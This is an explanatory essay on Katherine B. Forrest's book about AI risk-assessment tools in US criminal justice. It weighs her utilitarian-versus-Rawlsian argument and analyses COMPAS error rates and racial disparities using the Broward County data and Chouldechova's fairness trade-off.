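# Katherine B. Forrest's "When Machines Can Be Judge, Jury, and Executioner": the argument, the evidence and the replies

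## What is the book about, and what does a former judge bring to it?

*When Machines Can Be Judge, Jury, and Executioner* is a short 2021 book about artificial intelligence and justice by Katherine B. Forrest, who was a federal trial judge in New York from 2011 to 2018. Most of it is about risk-assessment tools. These are scoring methods, usually software, that estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. According to the publisher's summary on BookCurl, Forrest argues that the current tools rest on a utilitarian framework of justice that conflicts with the individual fairness of the US Constitution and Declaration of Independence.

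Utilitarianism is the view that the right act or rule is the one with the best total consequences for everyone affected. Justice as fairness, the theory of the American philosopher John Rawls, holds that each person has basic rights that nobody may trade for a greater total good. The two theories can lead to different decisions about whom to jail before trial. Suppose twenty out of a hundred accused people would commit a crime if released, and nobody can tell which twenty. A utilitarian weighs the crimes prevented against the harm of holding the other eighty, and may decide to hold all hundred. A follower of Rawls asks what entitles the state to lock up any of the eighty.

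Forrest sides with individual fairness but does not want courts to give up these tools altogether. Matías Aránguiz (2022), in a Chilean review also titled *When Machines Can Be Judge, Jury, and Executioner*, reports that she ends by asking for the tools to be completely redesigned.

### How a tool produces a score

A tool's designer starts by choosing the inputs, the facts about a person that will count. Forrest's article *Could Machines Do Criminal Justice Better?*, written in private practice after she left the bench, lists possible inputs: age, gender, race, education, history of violence, drug use, socio-economic status, prior arrests and gang affiliation. Some tools also use whether the person's parents have been in prison. Race is now rarely an explicit input. Jessica Eaglin, a law professor at Indiana University, told UVA Law's 2021 panel on artificial intelligence that most tools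 used race until about 1974 but had since dropped it.

The designer then needs records of past cases, with the same facts about each person and the outcome. The outcome is usually whether the person was arrested again within two or three years, so the tools predict contact with the police and only indirectly predict crime. The patterns in these records determine how much weight each input gets. If young people in the past cases were much more likely to be arrested again, youth gets a large weight.

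When a new defendant arrives, an officer enters the facts, and the software applies the weights and produces a score for a judge, a probation officer or a parole board. For example, a made-up tool with only two inputs might add three points for anyone under 25 and one point for each earlier arrest, so a 22-year-old man with four arrests would get seven. In the old records, six out of ten people with seven points were arrested again within two years. The tool's designer has labelled that "high risk", and the judge reads that label. The six-in-ten rate describes the earlier group, and the score doesn't show whether this particular man will be arrested again.

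Alex Chohlas-Wood, then head of the Stanford Computational Policy Lab, told the UVA Law panel that most real tools are simple enough to work out on the back of a napkin. They typically use inputs such as age and criminal history, he said, though companies often keep the formula private. The best-known tool is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), sold by Northpointe, now Equivant. According to Third Bit's *Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2026), it expresses the likelihood of reoffending as a number from one to ten.

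Nearly every US state and the federal system had taken up risk assessment in some form by the time The Appeal's *Risk Assessment Explained* came out, shortly after Congress passed the First Step Act of 2018. The uses go well beyond the courtroom. Julia Dressel, a software engineer at the non-profit Recidiviz, told the same UVA Law panel that officials consult scores when they decide:

- whether to hold someone before trial;
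- what sentence to impose;
- how closely to supervise someone on probation or parole, and whether to end probation early;
- which programmes a new prisoner may join.

Judges use risk scores in sentencing mostly in state courts. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge who served with Forrest on the Manhattan court, reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books. He attributes the practice partly to the National Center for State Courts, which has encouraged it since 2015. He adds that the federal government has its own tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, but uses it for narrower purposes, such as deciding which people on probation need closer supervision.

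Courts had a legitimate reason to want help. Chohlas-Wood's group found that in one jurisdiction, one judge detained half of defendants before trial while another released 90 per cent, even after adjusting for differences between the cases. A shared risk score might make such judges' decisions more consistent. Eaglin said supporters also promote the tools as a way to keep low-risk people out of prison. In the sentencing cases Rakoff had read, courts instead used predictions of reoffending to justify longer terms. Because the same score can be used for either purpose, arguments about the tools soon become arguments about what sentencing is for.

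### Why judges predict at all

American judges were predicting whether defendants would commit more crimes long before they had software for it, and federal judges are required by law to consider that risk. Under section 3553 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Imposition of a sentence*, a judge must choose a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" to serve a set of purposes. One is "to protect the public from further crimes of the defendant". The others include just punishment, deterrence, and giving the defendant needed training, medical care or other treatment.

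That last duty involves incapacitation, which means imprisoning someone to prevent further crimes rather than to punish the crime already committed. Congress enacted the provision in 1984 but supplied no method for predicting those crimes. Until recently, Rakoff writes, most judges looked at age and criminal record and presumed that a long record meant more crime to come. Few imposed the maximum sentence on that basis, particularly on non-violent offenders, people with a realistic prospect of rehabilitation, or people who had grown out of crime. He calls the exercise "educated guesswork at best".

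Whether a risk score improves on that guesswork depends partly on the facts and partly on what prison is meant to achieve. Chohlas-Wood told the UVA Law panel that risk assessment is generally a good aid if society wants to use prison to prevent future crime, and a poor one if the aim is rehabilitation. A judge bound by section 3553 must consider both aims.

### Forrest on the bench and after it

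Forrest spent most of her early career as a commercial litigator at the New York firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore, focusing on antitrust, copyright and digital media. She then worked in the Justice Department's antitrust division before joining the federal court in Manhattan in October 2011. She filled the seat Rakoff had vacated when he took senior status, a form of semi-retirement in which he still hears cases. Over the next seven years she presided over several thousand criminal and civil cases, according to Paul, Weiss' profile *Katherine B. Forrest*.

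As a judge, Forrest was willing to impose severe punishment. In 2015 she sentenced Ross Ulbricht, who had run the online drug market Silk Road, to life in prison without parole. She also had a strong view of the limits on detention, and in 2012 she blocked a federal law that allowed the military to hold people indefinitely for substantially supporting al-Qaeda, the Taliban or associated forces. An appeals court reversed her the following year because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue.

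In an interview with Benjamin (2024), *A Conversation With Technology Expert and former Judge Katherine B. Forrest*, Forrest traced her interest in artificial intelligence to her work as a young lawyer for music companies during the shift to digital distribution, and to a private interest in quantum physics and theories of consciousness. She first spoke publicly about artificial intelligence in 2017, to the Copyright Society, while still a judge. She left the bench in September 2018 to return to Cravath and is now vice chair of another New York firm, Paul, Weiss, where she also co-chairs the artificial intelligence group. Her later writing has moved on to machine sentience and legal status, as in Forrest (2024), *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*.

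The most useful thing Forrest brings from the bench is her admission, which Rakoff says she makes freely, that she still does not know whether her assessments of defendants were right. Rakoff, who remembers her reputation as a tough sentencer, quotes her as having based sentences in part on "my personal assessment of the individual's…likelihood of recidivating" (reoffending) and of the harm that new crimes would do. She felt that the law obliged her to do so.

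Forrest had years of practice at making such predictions and cannot say how well she did, so her argument can't simply be that wise judges are giving way to crude machines. The job was unlikely to teach her how accurate she was. A defendant whom a judge locks up as dangerous has little chance to prove the judge wrong, so that kind of mistake mostly stays hidden, while a defendant who gets a short sentence and commits a new crime may well end up back in court. She concludes from this that if the law demands predictions, good artificial intelligence could in theory help judges make them, which is a view more favorable to software than her title suggests. According to Rakoff, she objects that the present tools offer only the illusion of accuracy and fairness.

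Forrest knows first-hand the work of deciding how dangerous a person is, but she relies on the same manuals and published studies as everyone else for how the tools perform. Aránguiz values the book partly because he had not seen another work on COMPAS from the standpoint of a participant or user. That needs some qualification, because Forrest sat in a federal court, and judges who sentence with the help of scores sit mostly in state courts.

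### From an open question to a verdict

*Could Machines Do Criminal Justice Better?* shows an earlier stage of Forrest's thinking. She opens with the hopeful case that machines have no race, age, gender or economic position, and no innate bias unless someone programs it in. They might treat similar defendants alike, and perhaps reduce implicit prejudice where sensitivity training had failed. She then asks whether they might instead entrench the problems they were meant to solve.

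Forrest questions how a score's inputs and weights are chosen. The company that licenses the software picks the inputs, and no national or regional standard requires the person who picks them to know any psychology, criminology or sociology. She writes that, for all a court can tell, the inputs might be "plucked out of the air" by a young programmer. Someone also decides how much weight to give age relative to an arrest record, and a court can't easily learn who decided or why.

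Forrest gives most space to the data. If police have arrested people in some communities more readily than in others, a tool built on arrest records may repeat that pattern. Adding education and poverty as separate inputs can make this worse where both correlate with race. Records from one region may also be a poor guide to a defendant in another. Records can also become outdated, since a marijuana arrest in Colorado or Massachusetts stays on file after the state has legalized the drug. Forrest thinks judges could reasonably disagree about whether such an arrest should still count against someone, and she objects that a software company may decide this without anyone noticing.

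Forrest ends the article without coming down for or against artificial intelligence, concluding that its quality and limits will depend on the people who make it. Better engineering and proper standards could in principle meet nearly all of the article's criticisms. The book adds utilitarianism and Rawls, which the article does not mention, and with them a harder objection, that even a tool with well-chosen inputs and clean data might treat people as members of a group when the Constitution promises them something as individuals.

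### The book and its reviewers

World Scientific, a Singapore publisher, brought the book out in the first half of 2021. The bookseller Readings, in its listing for *When Machines Can Be Judge, Jury, and Executioner*, gives the date as 18 June and the length as 158 pages, of which the text takes up about 135. (Aránguiz's review has it as a book of 368 pages from 2019, and is wrong on both counts.)

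In twelve short chapters, Forrest begins with philosophy, in "Utilitarianism versus Justice as Fairness", then explains how artificial intelligence works and spends four pages on why decisions about liberty need to be transparent. She then compares human and machine decision-making over two chapters. According to Aránguiz, she describes human choices as a mixture of random guesses, intuition, rules, ethics, social norms, associations, biases and data, and he takes her to imply that nobody could transfer all of that to a machine. Much of the writing is close to memoir, with examples from her courtroom.

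After a chapter on the long history of people assessing one another's risk, she spends four chapters on the tools themselves, filling more than 60 pages, close to half of the text. They cover the tools' "moderate accuracy", COMPAS as a case study, its rivals, and the trade-off she believes designers have made. The chapter on that trade-off, "Accuracy over Fairness", is the longest in the book. Chapter 11 covers lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a person approving each strike, and explains the "executioner" in the title. A two-page conclusion follows.

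Reviewers were mostly favourable. Rakoff calls the book "short but incisive" and shares its low opinion of the current tools. Conklin and Wu (2021), in *Justice by Algorithm*, write that it "does an excellent job" on fairness and racial disparities. Henderson (2022), in *When Machines Can Be Judge, Jury, and Executioner (Book Review)*, calls much of it "accurate and pressing" but has reservations about how Forrest compares machines with judges and what she counts as artificial intelligence. Aránguiz says it is not an exhaustive study of criminology or computing, but finds it valuable and fresher than most writing on "robot judges". Judge Xavier Rodriguez reviewed it for the legal news service Law360 in May 2021, in *Judging A Book*, and Robert Sanger reviewed it for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers in June 2022. A law librarians' journal also reviewed it in 2023.

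## Why does Forrest call these tools utilitarian, and does the argument hold?

Forrest's main objection to risk-assessment tools is to the idea of justice behind them, so it would apply even to a tool that made few mistakes. She put it most directly in her interview with Benjamin, where she said that artificial intelligence "by its nature, reduces to a utilitarian theory of justice", because it looks for patterns in data and gives the most weight to the most common ones. She argues that it therefore serves the majority even when that hurts the minority. She thinks this moves away from the individual liberties that underlie the Constitution, and that for a long time to come a human judge must set the penalty.

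In his review of *When Machines Can Be Judge, Jury, and Executioner*, Aránguiz also reports that Forrest finds the use of artificial intelligence in justice utilitarian in both its design and its aims. Combining the interview and the review gives an argument in five steps.

1. Designers build the tools to be right across a group, and cannot make them right about every person in it.
2. Courts that rely on the tools will therefore lock up some people who would have done no harm, for the benefit of everyone else.
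3. A utilitarian can accept that trade if the benefit is large enough.
4. A legal system founded on individual rights cannot accept it.
5. The tools as now designed therefore do not fit criminal justice.

The first step is sound. Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, explained why at the UVA Law panel. Suppose a tool gives Mr Jones a seven, meaning that he is 70 per cent likely to reoffend, and 70 per cent of all the people with a seven reoffend. The tool was then perfectly accurate, but nobody can say whether it was right about Jones, since a 70 per cent chance means he might or might not reoffend. Designers also tend to choose the weights that minimise the total error over all past cases, and that total doesn't depend on who suffers from the errors.

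However, Forrest's answer to Benjamin blurs the difference between a statistical fact about the most common pattern in a set of records and utilitarianism, which is a view about welfare. A utilitarian also does not always side with the larger number of people, because a severe harm to a few can outweigh a slight benefit to many. This matters for the third step, where the size of the harm determines the answer.

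### What Rawls objected to

Forrest's first chapter contrasts utilitarianism with Rawls's justice as fairness. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A woman may reasonably put up with the dentist today to have healthy teeth next year, because she gets both the pain and the benefit. Rawls thought utilitarians reason about a whole society as if it were that one woman. They add up everyone's gains and losses, and it matters only indirectly that one person gets the pain and another the benefit.

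Rawls's alternative begins with the original position, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be in it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, he argues that they would prefer justice as fairness to utilitarianism. The Prindle Institute (2026), discussing fairness in algorithms, stresses that he had in mind free and equal people who are willing to propose and accept fair terms. A defendant seems unlikely to accept the term "we may hold you because many people with your age and record were arrested again".

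But the original position doesn't settle the matter so easily, because someone choosing rules there might turn out to be either a harmless defendant with a high score or the victim of a crime that detention would have prevented. Rawls was also writing about the main institutions of a society, which are far removed from a single bail decision. Forrest needs a further premise, that liberty from detention is among the basic rights that nobody may trade away for general safety. Many people hold that view, but the Supreme Court allows exceptions. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), it upheld a federal law that lets judges detain dangerous defendants before trial, reasoning that public safety can sometimes outweigh a person's liberty. So the fourth step is a claim about what the Constitution ought to mean, and it is too strong as a description of how courts now apply it.

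### Jailing the young

Forrest uses an extreme case to show where utilitarian thinking leads. As Aránguiz relays it, a society that followed utilitarian logic should imprison all its young people to protect everyone else, since the young commit most crime.

Few utilitarians would agree, because they would also count the harm to the people in prison. Most young people commit no serious crime, and Rakoff points out in The New York Review of Books that the vast majority of adolescents who do offend stop as they mature. The policy would take years of schooling, work and family life from millions of people to prevent a much smaller number of crimes, many of them by people who were about to stop anyway. A follower of Rawls could still answer that utilitarians reject the policy for the wrong reason, since they would have to support it if young people were dangerous enough or prison comfortable enough.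 That is a fair objection to utilitarianism, but it doesn't show that utilitarians must support jailing the young in the world as it is.

Suppose a tool flags 100 people as high risk. If a court released them, 60 would each commit one crime in the next year and 40 would commit none, but nobody can tell who is in which group. The court holds all 100 for the year. This prevents 60 crimes and takes a year of liberty from each of the 40 people who would have committed none. Some of those 40 also lose jobs or homes.

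A utilitarian has to compare a certain harm with an uncertain one. *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests* (Bracanović, 2025) quotes the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, who says that one certain unit of benefit is better than a 10 per cent chance of five units, but a 50 per cent chance of three units is better than one certain unit. His rule amounts to multiplying the size of each outcome by its probability.

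Let *H* be the harm that a year in prison does to one person, and *C* the harm of one crime. Prison hurts the 60 as well as the 40, so detention does 100*H* of harm and prevents 60*C*. It is worth doing only if 60*C* is greater than 100*H*, so the average crime must be more than about 1.7 times as bad as a year in prison. Whether detention is worthwhile therefore depends on the crime, since murder is far above that threshold and shoplifting far below it.

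A utilitarian must also compare prison with the alternatives. Suppose that close supervision would prevent half the crimes while doing a tenth as much harm as prison. Supervising all 100 people would then prevent 30 crimes and do 10*H* of harm. Imprisoning them instead would prevent another 30 crimes but do another 90*H* of harm, so for prison to be justified, the average crime would now have to be more than three times as bad as a year in prison.

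Two law professors, Mayson and Stevenson, have tried to measure this comparison for people awaiting trial. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, they asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of a particular crime and spending a particular length of time locked up. They found that the official reasoning, which weighs the crimes prevented against the liberty lost, "cannot begin to justify our current detention rates". In The Appeal's *Virtually No One Is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, they write that detention on those grounds should be "exceedingly uncommon". Survey answers are a rough guide to how bad jail is, particularly when they come from people who have never been there. But if the findings are roughly right, a consistent utilitarian would release a great many of the people whom American courts now hold before trial. Forrest would then be wrong to treat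 the present use of the tools as what utilitarianism recommends, though she may still be right that people who defend that use talk in utilitarian terms.

A follower of Rawls would ask how the court could justify its decision to one of the 40. He has lost a year to make other people safer, and nothing he did distinguishes him from the people the court released. He only resembled a group considered more likely to reoffend. A better tool would only partly answer this objection. If 95 of the 100 would have reoffended, a utilitarian would find detention much easier to defend, but the court would still owe the other five an explanation.

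Taken strictly, this objection rules out much more than software. Every criminal court convicts some innocent people, and legislators know that when they fund the courts. A defender of Forrest can reply that a trial at least examines what the particular defendant did. Bracanović describes a 2009 case in Berlin in which DNA on a glove from a jewellery robbery matched a pair of identical twins. At least one of them had almost certainly been there, but investigators could not show which, so both went free.

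Bracanović draws a different lesson from the twins. He argues that guilt is a fact about the past and so requires proof about an individual, whereas the risk of reoffending is a probability whoever estimates it. If the twins had been convicted and later applied for parole, statistics would have been a proper basis for the decision. He agrees with Forrest that the tools fit utilitarianism, but he counts this in their favour.

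Bracanović's case is weak where he claims that a conviction may reduce the weight of an offender's interests. He supports this with Singer's example of giving both of two morphine doses to the earthquake victim in greater pain, but she gets more morphine because she is suffering more, regardless of her past conduct. A utilitarian who counts everyone's interests equally should count a prisoner's lost year in full. The distinction between guilt and risk is more persuasive, especially for parole, where the prisoner is already serving a sentence for a proven crime. It is much less persuasive for people awaiting trial, who, as Mayson and Stevenson note, have the same right to liberty as anyone else, and Forrest's argument is strongest in their case.

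### The software or the sentencing law?

Rakoff objects to incapacitation itself, whether or not a computer makes the prediction. He thinks a defendant who gets extra time because of a prediction is being punished for crimes he has not committed. A perfectly fair and much more accurate tool would not change his mind. A law firm commenting on Mondaq takes up the same point and expects the tools to become more accurate than any individual judge, but that would not settle whether it is right to punish people for predicted crimes.

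If Rakoff is right, the utilitarian aim lies mainly in the sentencing statute, and a score is one way of carrying out the statute's instruction to protect the public. In his early essay "Two Concepts of Rules", Rawls defended utilitarianism by separating the reasons for having a practice from the reasons for a particular act within it, as Allan (2020) explains in *John Rawls*. Legislators might set up a system of punishment because it will benefit society, while the judge punishes a man because he broke the law. The federal statute breaks down that division because it requires the judge to consider future consequences as well.

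Alex Chohlas-Wood described algorithms to the UVA Law panel as simply policies, like anything else a government does, and thinks people must settle what prison is for before they judge the tool. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter in a collection edited by Ryberg and Roberts, similarly says that people can't know whether a reform is an improvement unless they know what ideal it is meant to approach.

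Forrest's argument gives no reason to object when a court uses the tools to release someone. The supporters whom Jessica Eaglin described to the panel want the tools to keep low-risk people out of prison, and they regard longer sentences for high scorers as a misuse. Slobogin (2021) argues in *Preventive Justice* that the tools could in theory reduce the number of people of every ethnicity in jail and prison and shorten terms for low-risk offenders, while still protecting the public from the most dangerous. The Center for Court Innovation's *Demystifying Risk Assessment* says the tools have already helped divert low-risk groups from jail and prison.

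Eaglin herself is not reassured. She finds it unsurprising that judges give high scorers longer sentences, since a high score implies that they should, and she thinks the focus on low scorers distracts people from asking why the others scored high. A second invented example may show a further problem. Two men commit the same burglary, and the one with the low score gets probation while the one with the high score gets two years. Supporters say the score made the first man's sentence lighter. The second man may say it made his heavier, and to decide between them one needs to know what sentence a burglar would have got without any score.

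Slobogin's subtitle mentions one possible defence, a theory called limiting retributivism. The seriousness of the crime sets an upper and a lower limit on the sentence, and considerations such as risk determine where the sentence falls between them. If two years is the most that the burglary deserves, none of the second man's time is punishment for crimes he might commit. Rakoff rejects a cruder version of this defence, on which any sentence within the legislature's maximum is acceptable, because the defendant still gets more time on the basis of a guess. His reply is convincing where the maximum is very high, but less so where the range is narrow and depends on what the crime itself deserves.

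Even so, Forrest has some grounds for blaming the design. Someone has to decide where "high risk" begins. A lower cut-off means more harmless people in custody and fewer missed offenders, so whoever sets it is choosing which people to sacrifice for the sake of others, and defendants have no say in that choice.

According to the publisher's description on Blackwell's, Forrest says that the tools' designers and users have allowed some compromise between accuracy and individual fairness. A judge who has a number for risk, but none for what the defendant deserves or how he might reform, could also easily give risk too much weight. Rakoff fears that much better algorithms would make this worse, drawing judges towards incapacitation and away from alternatives to prison.

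### Does a judge working alone make the same trade?

The argument mostly holds, but it also applies to judges who predict without software. Before the software arrived, judges relied on age and criminal record, which predict what a defendant will do only because of what other people of that age and with that record have done. When Forrest made predictions without a score, she must also have given some defendants extra time for crimes they would never have committed. Bracanović argues that judges, parole boards and algorithms all predict with the same aim and much the same data.

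Forrest also worked with the federal sentencing guidelines, which sort defendants into groups as these tools do, but without artificial intelligence. Bracanović describes the guidelines' Sentencing Table, which combines 43 offence levels with six categories of criminal history to give 258 cells, each with its own range of sentences. A defendant with a longer record moves to a cell with a higher range, partly because a long record is a sign of future crime. Many judges resented the guidelines as an attack on their independence.

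A judge can still notice something that a formula's designers did not think to include, such as a new baby or a brother who has offered the defendant a job. Bracanović cites other scholars' warning that an algorithm may not distinguish an offender who feels remorse from one whose lawyer expresses it for him, but he doubts that this matters much for predicting reoffending. Eaglin told the panel that judges once saw their task as asking how a person had ended up in court and what punishment would suit him. She said that guidelines and risk scores have moved judges towards a standard process for sorting individuals.

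A mistake in a widely used formula also reaches more people than one judge's prejudices do, because it affects defendants in every court that uses the formula. But a researcher can find and correct that mistake, and Hellman reminded the panel that a judge's mind is a black box too. These are reasons to prefer one predictor to another, but a judge's prediction still trades one person's liberty for other people's safety, just as a formula's does. The argument from individual rights, if it succeeds, therefore counts against Forrest's own former practice as well.

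### Other countries, and weapons

Aránguiz objects that Forrest draws a general conclusion about artificial intelligence in justice from American courts alone. He says she assumes that any such system aims only at efficiency. The Nation (2026) gives her assumption some support, since it describes courts from Britain to Morocco using the technology to streamline their work. Argentina has used ChatGPT to draft rulings, and the Chinese government says that artificial intelligence decides millions of cases a year, including financial disputes and product-liability claims.

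But efficiency is not the same as utilitarianism. A court that settles a debt claim faster is not holding anyone in custody for the good of others, and a Rawlsian may also want quick trials. Aránguiz is therefore right that the general conclusion goes too far, even though foreign courts seem to care about efficiency. His objection does not weaken the narrower claim about American risk scores.

Forrest extends her argument beyond the courtroom in a 12-page chapter on lethal autonomous weapons. The publisher presents these weapons as her second example of artificial intelligence in decisions about liberty. A weapon's software classifies a person as a target because he resembles other targets, much as a risk tool classifies a defendant, and some of the people the weapon selects will be harmless. Human Rights Watch objects that such weapons "reduce people to data points", and many defendants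 could say the same of their risk scores. Accuracy may not answer the objection here either. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argues against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than soldiers do.

But the comparison has limits. Soldiers may lawfully attack enemy fighters for being on the other side, without proof that any of them has done wrong, so war already allows a kind of group judgement that a criminal trial forbids. A risk score also goes to a judge, who can ignore it, whereas an autonomous weapon fires without a human decision. Henderson thinks the whole subject is a distraction. He writes that courts will get nowhere good by turning to autonomous weapons when the question is whether to run a few facts about an arrestee through a formula to estimate her chance of appearing for trial.

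Henderson also objects to the term "artificial intelligence", which he thinks is far too broad. He says judges should certainly have calculators, but countless systems fall between a calculator and a truly intelligent machine, and each needs separate testing in the setting where courts use it. Forrest made a similar distinction in her earlier article, where she defined artificial intelligence as software that learns and goes beyond its initial instructions, unlike software that only carries them out. Many of the tools in American courts don't meet that definition. A designer may use a computer to find the weights, but the finished tool can be a fixed table of points for age and past arrests that doesn't update with new cases.

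## How accurate are the tools, and do they treat Black and white defendants alike?

According to Rakoff in The New York Review of Books, Forrest puts the tools' error rate at 30 to 40 per cent and finds them "materially worse at predicting recidivism and violence for Black defendants". The first claim is about right for COMPAS, but "error rate" can mean several things. The second is harder to support, because the racial difference is much clearer in the kind of mistakes the tool makes than in how many it makes.

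### Thirty to forty per cent of what?

Rakoff takes the figure to mean that of every ten people labelled high risk, three or four will not reoffend. The Prindle Institute's *Automation in the Courtroom* also takes the figure from Forrest, but applies it to people labelled low risk, three or four in ten of whom will reoffend. Wrong high-risk labels can put harmless people in jail, and wrong low-risk labels can release people who go on to offend. An error rate can also mean the share of all labels, high and low, that turn out wrong. Conklin and Wu evidently saw a problem here, since their review of the book discusses the "proper understanding" of the term.

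The best-known public data come from the news organisation ProPublica, which described its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016). ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and searched court and jail records for new arrests over the next two years. It left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. It counted both "medium" and "high" labels as predictions of reoffending, because the COMPAS developer's guide said supervision agencies take more interest in both than in a low score.

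COMPAS labelled 3,317 of 7,214 people in Broward County medium or high risk, and 1,282 of those had no new arrest. It labelled the other 3,897 low risk, and 1,216 of those had a new arrest. So 39 per cent of the higher-risk labels were wrong, as were 31 per cent of the low-risk labels and 35 per cent of all labels. Forrest's figure happens to fit these results on all three readings. The two kinds of mistake were almost equally common here, although Rakoff adds that most mistakes are wrong predictions of new crime.

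COMPAS also produces a separate score for violent crime, and its error rate depends heavily on which labels are counted. Of the 1,986 people labelled medium or high risk for violence, only 389 had a new arrest for a violent crime, so 80 per cent of those labels were wrong. Across all 6,454 people in the sample, only 30 per cent of labels were wrong, because violent crime was rare and most of the low-risk labels were right. Labelling everyone low risk would have been wrong only 11 per cent of the time. A judge who knew only the 30 per cent error rate would greatly underestimate how often a medium or high label was wrong.

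The developer prefers to report the AUC, the chance that a tool scores a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) lists seven studies with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.74, and describes values of 0.70 and over as moderate to strong. Larson and colleagues got 0.66 on a similar measure. Rakoff says that the company's own validation studies show error rates of 27 to 37 per cent, but an error rate is not interchangeable with an AUC. An AUC of 0.70 means that the tool ranks seven pairs in ten correctly, not that it mislabels three people in ten. The share of people mislabelled depends on where the designer puts the cut-off and how many people reoffend.

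The ten-point score ranks a person against a comparison group of offenders, so a four doesn't mean a 40 per cent chance of reoffending. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* explains that someone with a four looks less risky than 60 per cent of the group and more risky than 30 per cent.

Other tools do about as well, and more complex software has added little accuracy. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a 2022 review, found an average AUC of 0.74 for recidivism models built with machine learning, and the complex ones did no better than logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Tools have often had little independent testing. Larson and colleagues cite a 2013 survey of 19 American tools, most of which had only one or two US validation studies, frequently by the people who built them. Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention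 Center*, notes that tools often predict less well in a new place than in their first tests. Forrest's phrase "moderate accuracy" is a fair summary of these findings.

### Broward County by race

ProPublica's counts allow anyone to work out the rates for Black and white defendants separately.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low label | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high label | 805 | 349 |
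| New arrest, low label | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high label | 1,369 | 505 |
| **False positive rate** | 45% | 23% |
| **False negative rate** | 28% | 48% |
| **Predictive value** | 63% | 59% |
| **Share of all labels that were wrong** | 36% | 33% |

The false positive rate covers only people who did not reoffend. COMPAS gave a medium or high label to 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants in that group (45 per cent) and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants (23 per cent). Black defendants who did not reoffend were therefore nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk. White defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black reoffenders to have been labelled low risk. When Larson and colleagues counted only "high" labels as predictions of crime, the gap in false positive rates remained, at 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants.

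Northpointe replied that this was the wrong test. The company compared predictive value, the share of people labelled higher-risk who went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reports that COMPAS passed this test at the cut-offs that mattered, and her own analysis of the Broward data agreed. The predictive values were 63 and 59 per cent for the two groups, so a judge could read a higher-risk label in much the same way whatever the defendant's race.

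Both sides had their numbers right, but neither set of numbers shows that COMPAS is materially worse at predicting whether Black defendants will reoffend than whether white defendants will. It was wrong about 36 per cent of Black defendants and 33 per cent of white defendants. When it ranked pairs of defendants by risk, it was right for 62.3 per cent of Black pairs and 62.5 per cent of white pairs. Some evidence does support Forrest. High-risk white defendants reoffended at 3.6 times the rate of low-risk white defendants, while the ratio for Black defendants was 3.0, though this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

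Rakoff goes too far when he writes that the tools' greater unreliability for defendants of colour "is not in dispute". He also quotes Forrest's claim that the tools "produce different results for Black versus white offenders". That claim is correct, and Black people who would not have reoffended bear much of the harm from the difference.

Forrest makes a similar charge against the federal tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA). Rakoff quotes her as saying that its "predictive accuracy is higher for white than Black offenders". Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp reached a more favourable conclusion in a study of about 34,000 federal offenders, the largest that Larson and colleagues found. Black offenders had higher average scores, but Skeem and Lowenkamp did not attribute the difference to bias. Lowenkamp worked for the office that developed the tool, so an outside check would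 be welcome.

Chouldechova also describes early findings that Black and white people with the same PCRA score reoffended at about the same rate, while the rates for men and women with the same score differed. Forrest could still be right, because a tool can meet this test for race and still be worse at distinguishing reoffenders from others in one racial group. A high PCRA score may also benefit some people, since it can lead to more help as well as closer supervision.

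### Why a tool cannot be equal in every way

ProPublica wanted equal false positive and false negative rates, and Northpointe wanted equal predictive values. Chouldechova proved that an imperfect tool can't meet both standards when one group reoffends more often than the other.

Take a group of *N* people and let *p* be the share who reoffend. Write PPV for the predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. The number of reoffenders is *Np*, and the tool correctly flags *Np*(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a predictive value of 60 per cent, for example, each six correct flags come with four wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of harmless people with a high-risk label, and dividing by all the harmless people, *N*(1 − *p*), gives her formula:

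FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In Broward County, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants had a new arrest. If a designer rebuilt COMPAS to have a predictive value of 60 per cent and a false negative rate of 35 per cent for both races, the formula would give a false positive rate of 45 per cent for Black defendants and 28 per cent for white defendants. The gap would come entirely from the difference in *p*, the share of each group with a new arrest.

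The conflict would disappear if both groups reoffended at the same rate, or if the tool never made a mistake. Otherwise a designer has to give something up. Raising the cut-off for Black defendants would lower their false positive rate, but a high-risk label would then mean something different for each race. Two people with identical scores could also get different labels because of their race, which would be hard to defend in court.

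Some researchers think the false positive rate is a poor test of fairness. New America's *Designing Equitable Algorithms for Criminal Justice Reform* notes that police could lower it for Black defendants by arresting more low-risk Black people. If Broward's police had arrested another 500 Black people who got low scores and never reoffended, the rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 45 to 35 per cent. COMPAS would have looked fairer by this measure, though nobody would have been better off and 500 more people would have had an arrest on their record.

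In "Measuring Algorithmic Fairness" (2020), the Virginia law professor Deborah Hellman argues instead that equal predictive value concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness mostly concerns how the state treats people. She prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, because it reflects the relative weight placed on the harm of detaining a harmless person and the harm of releasing a dangerous one. She considers a difference in this ratio between groups a reason to suspect unfairness, but not proof of it.

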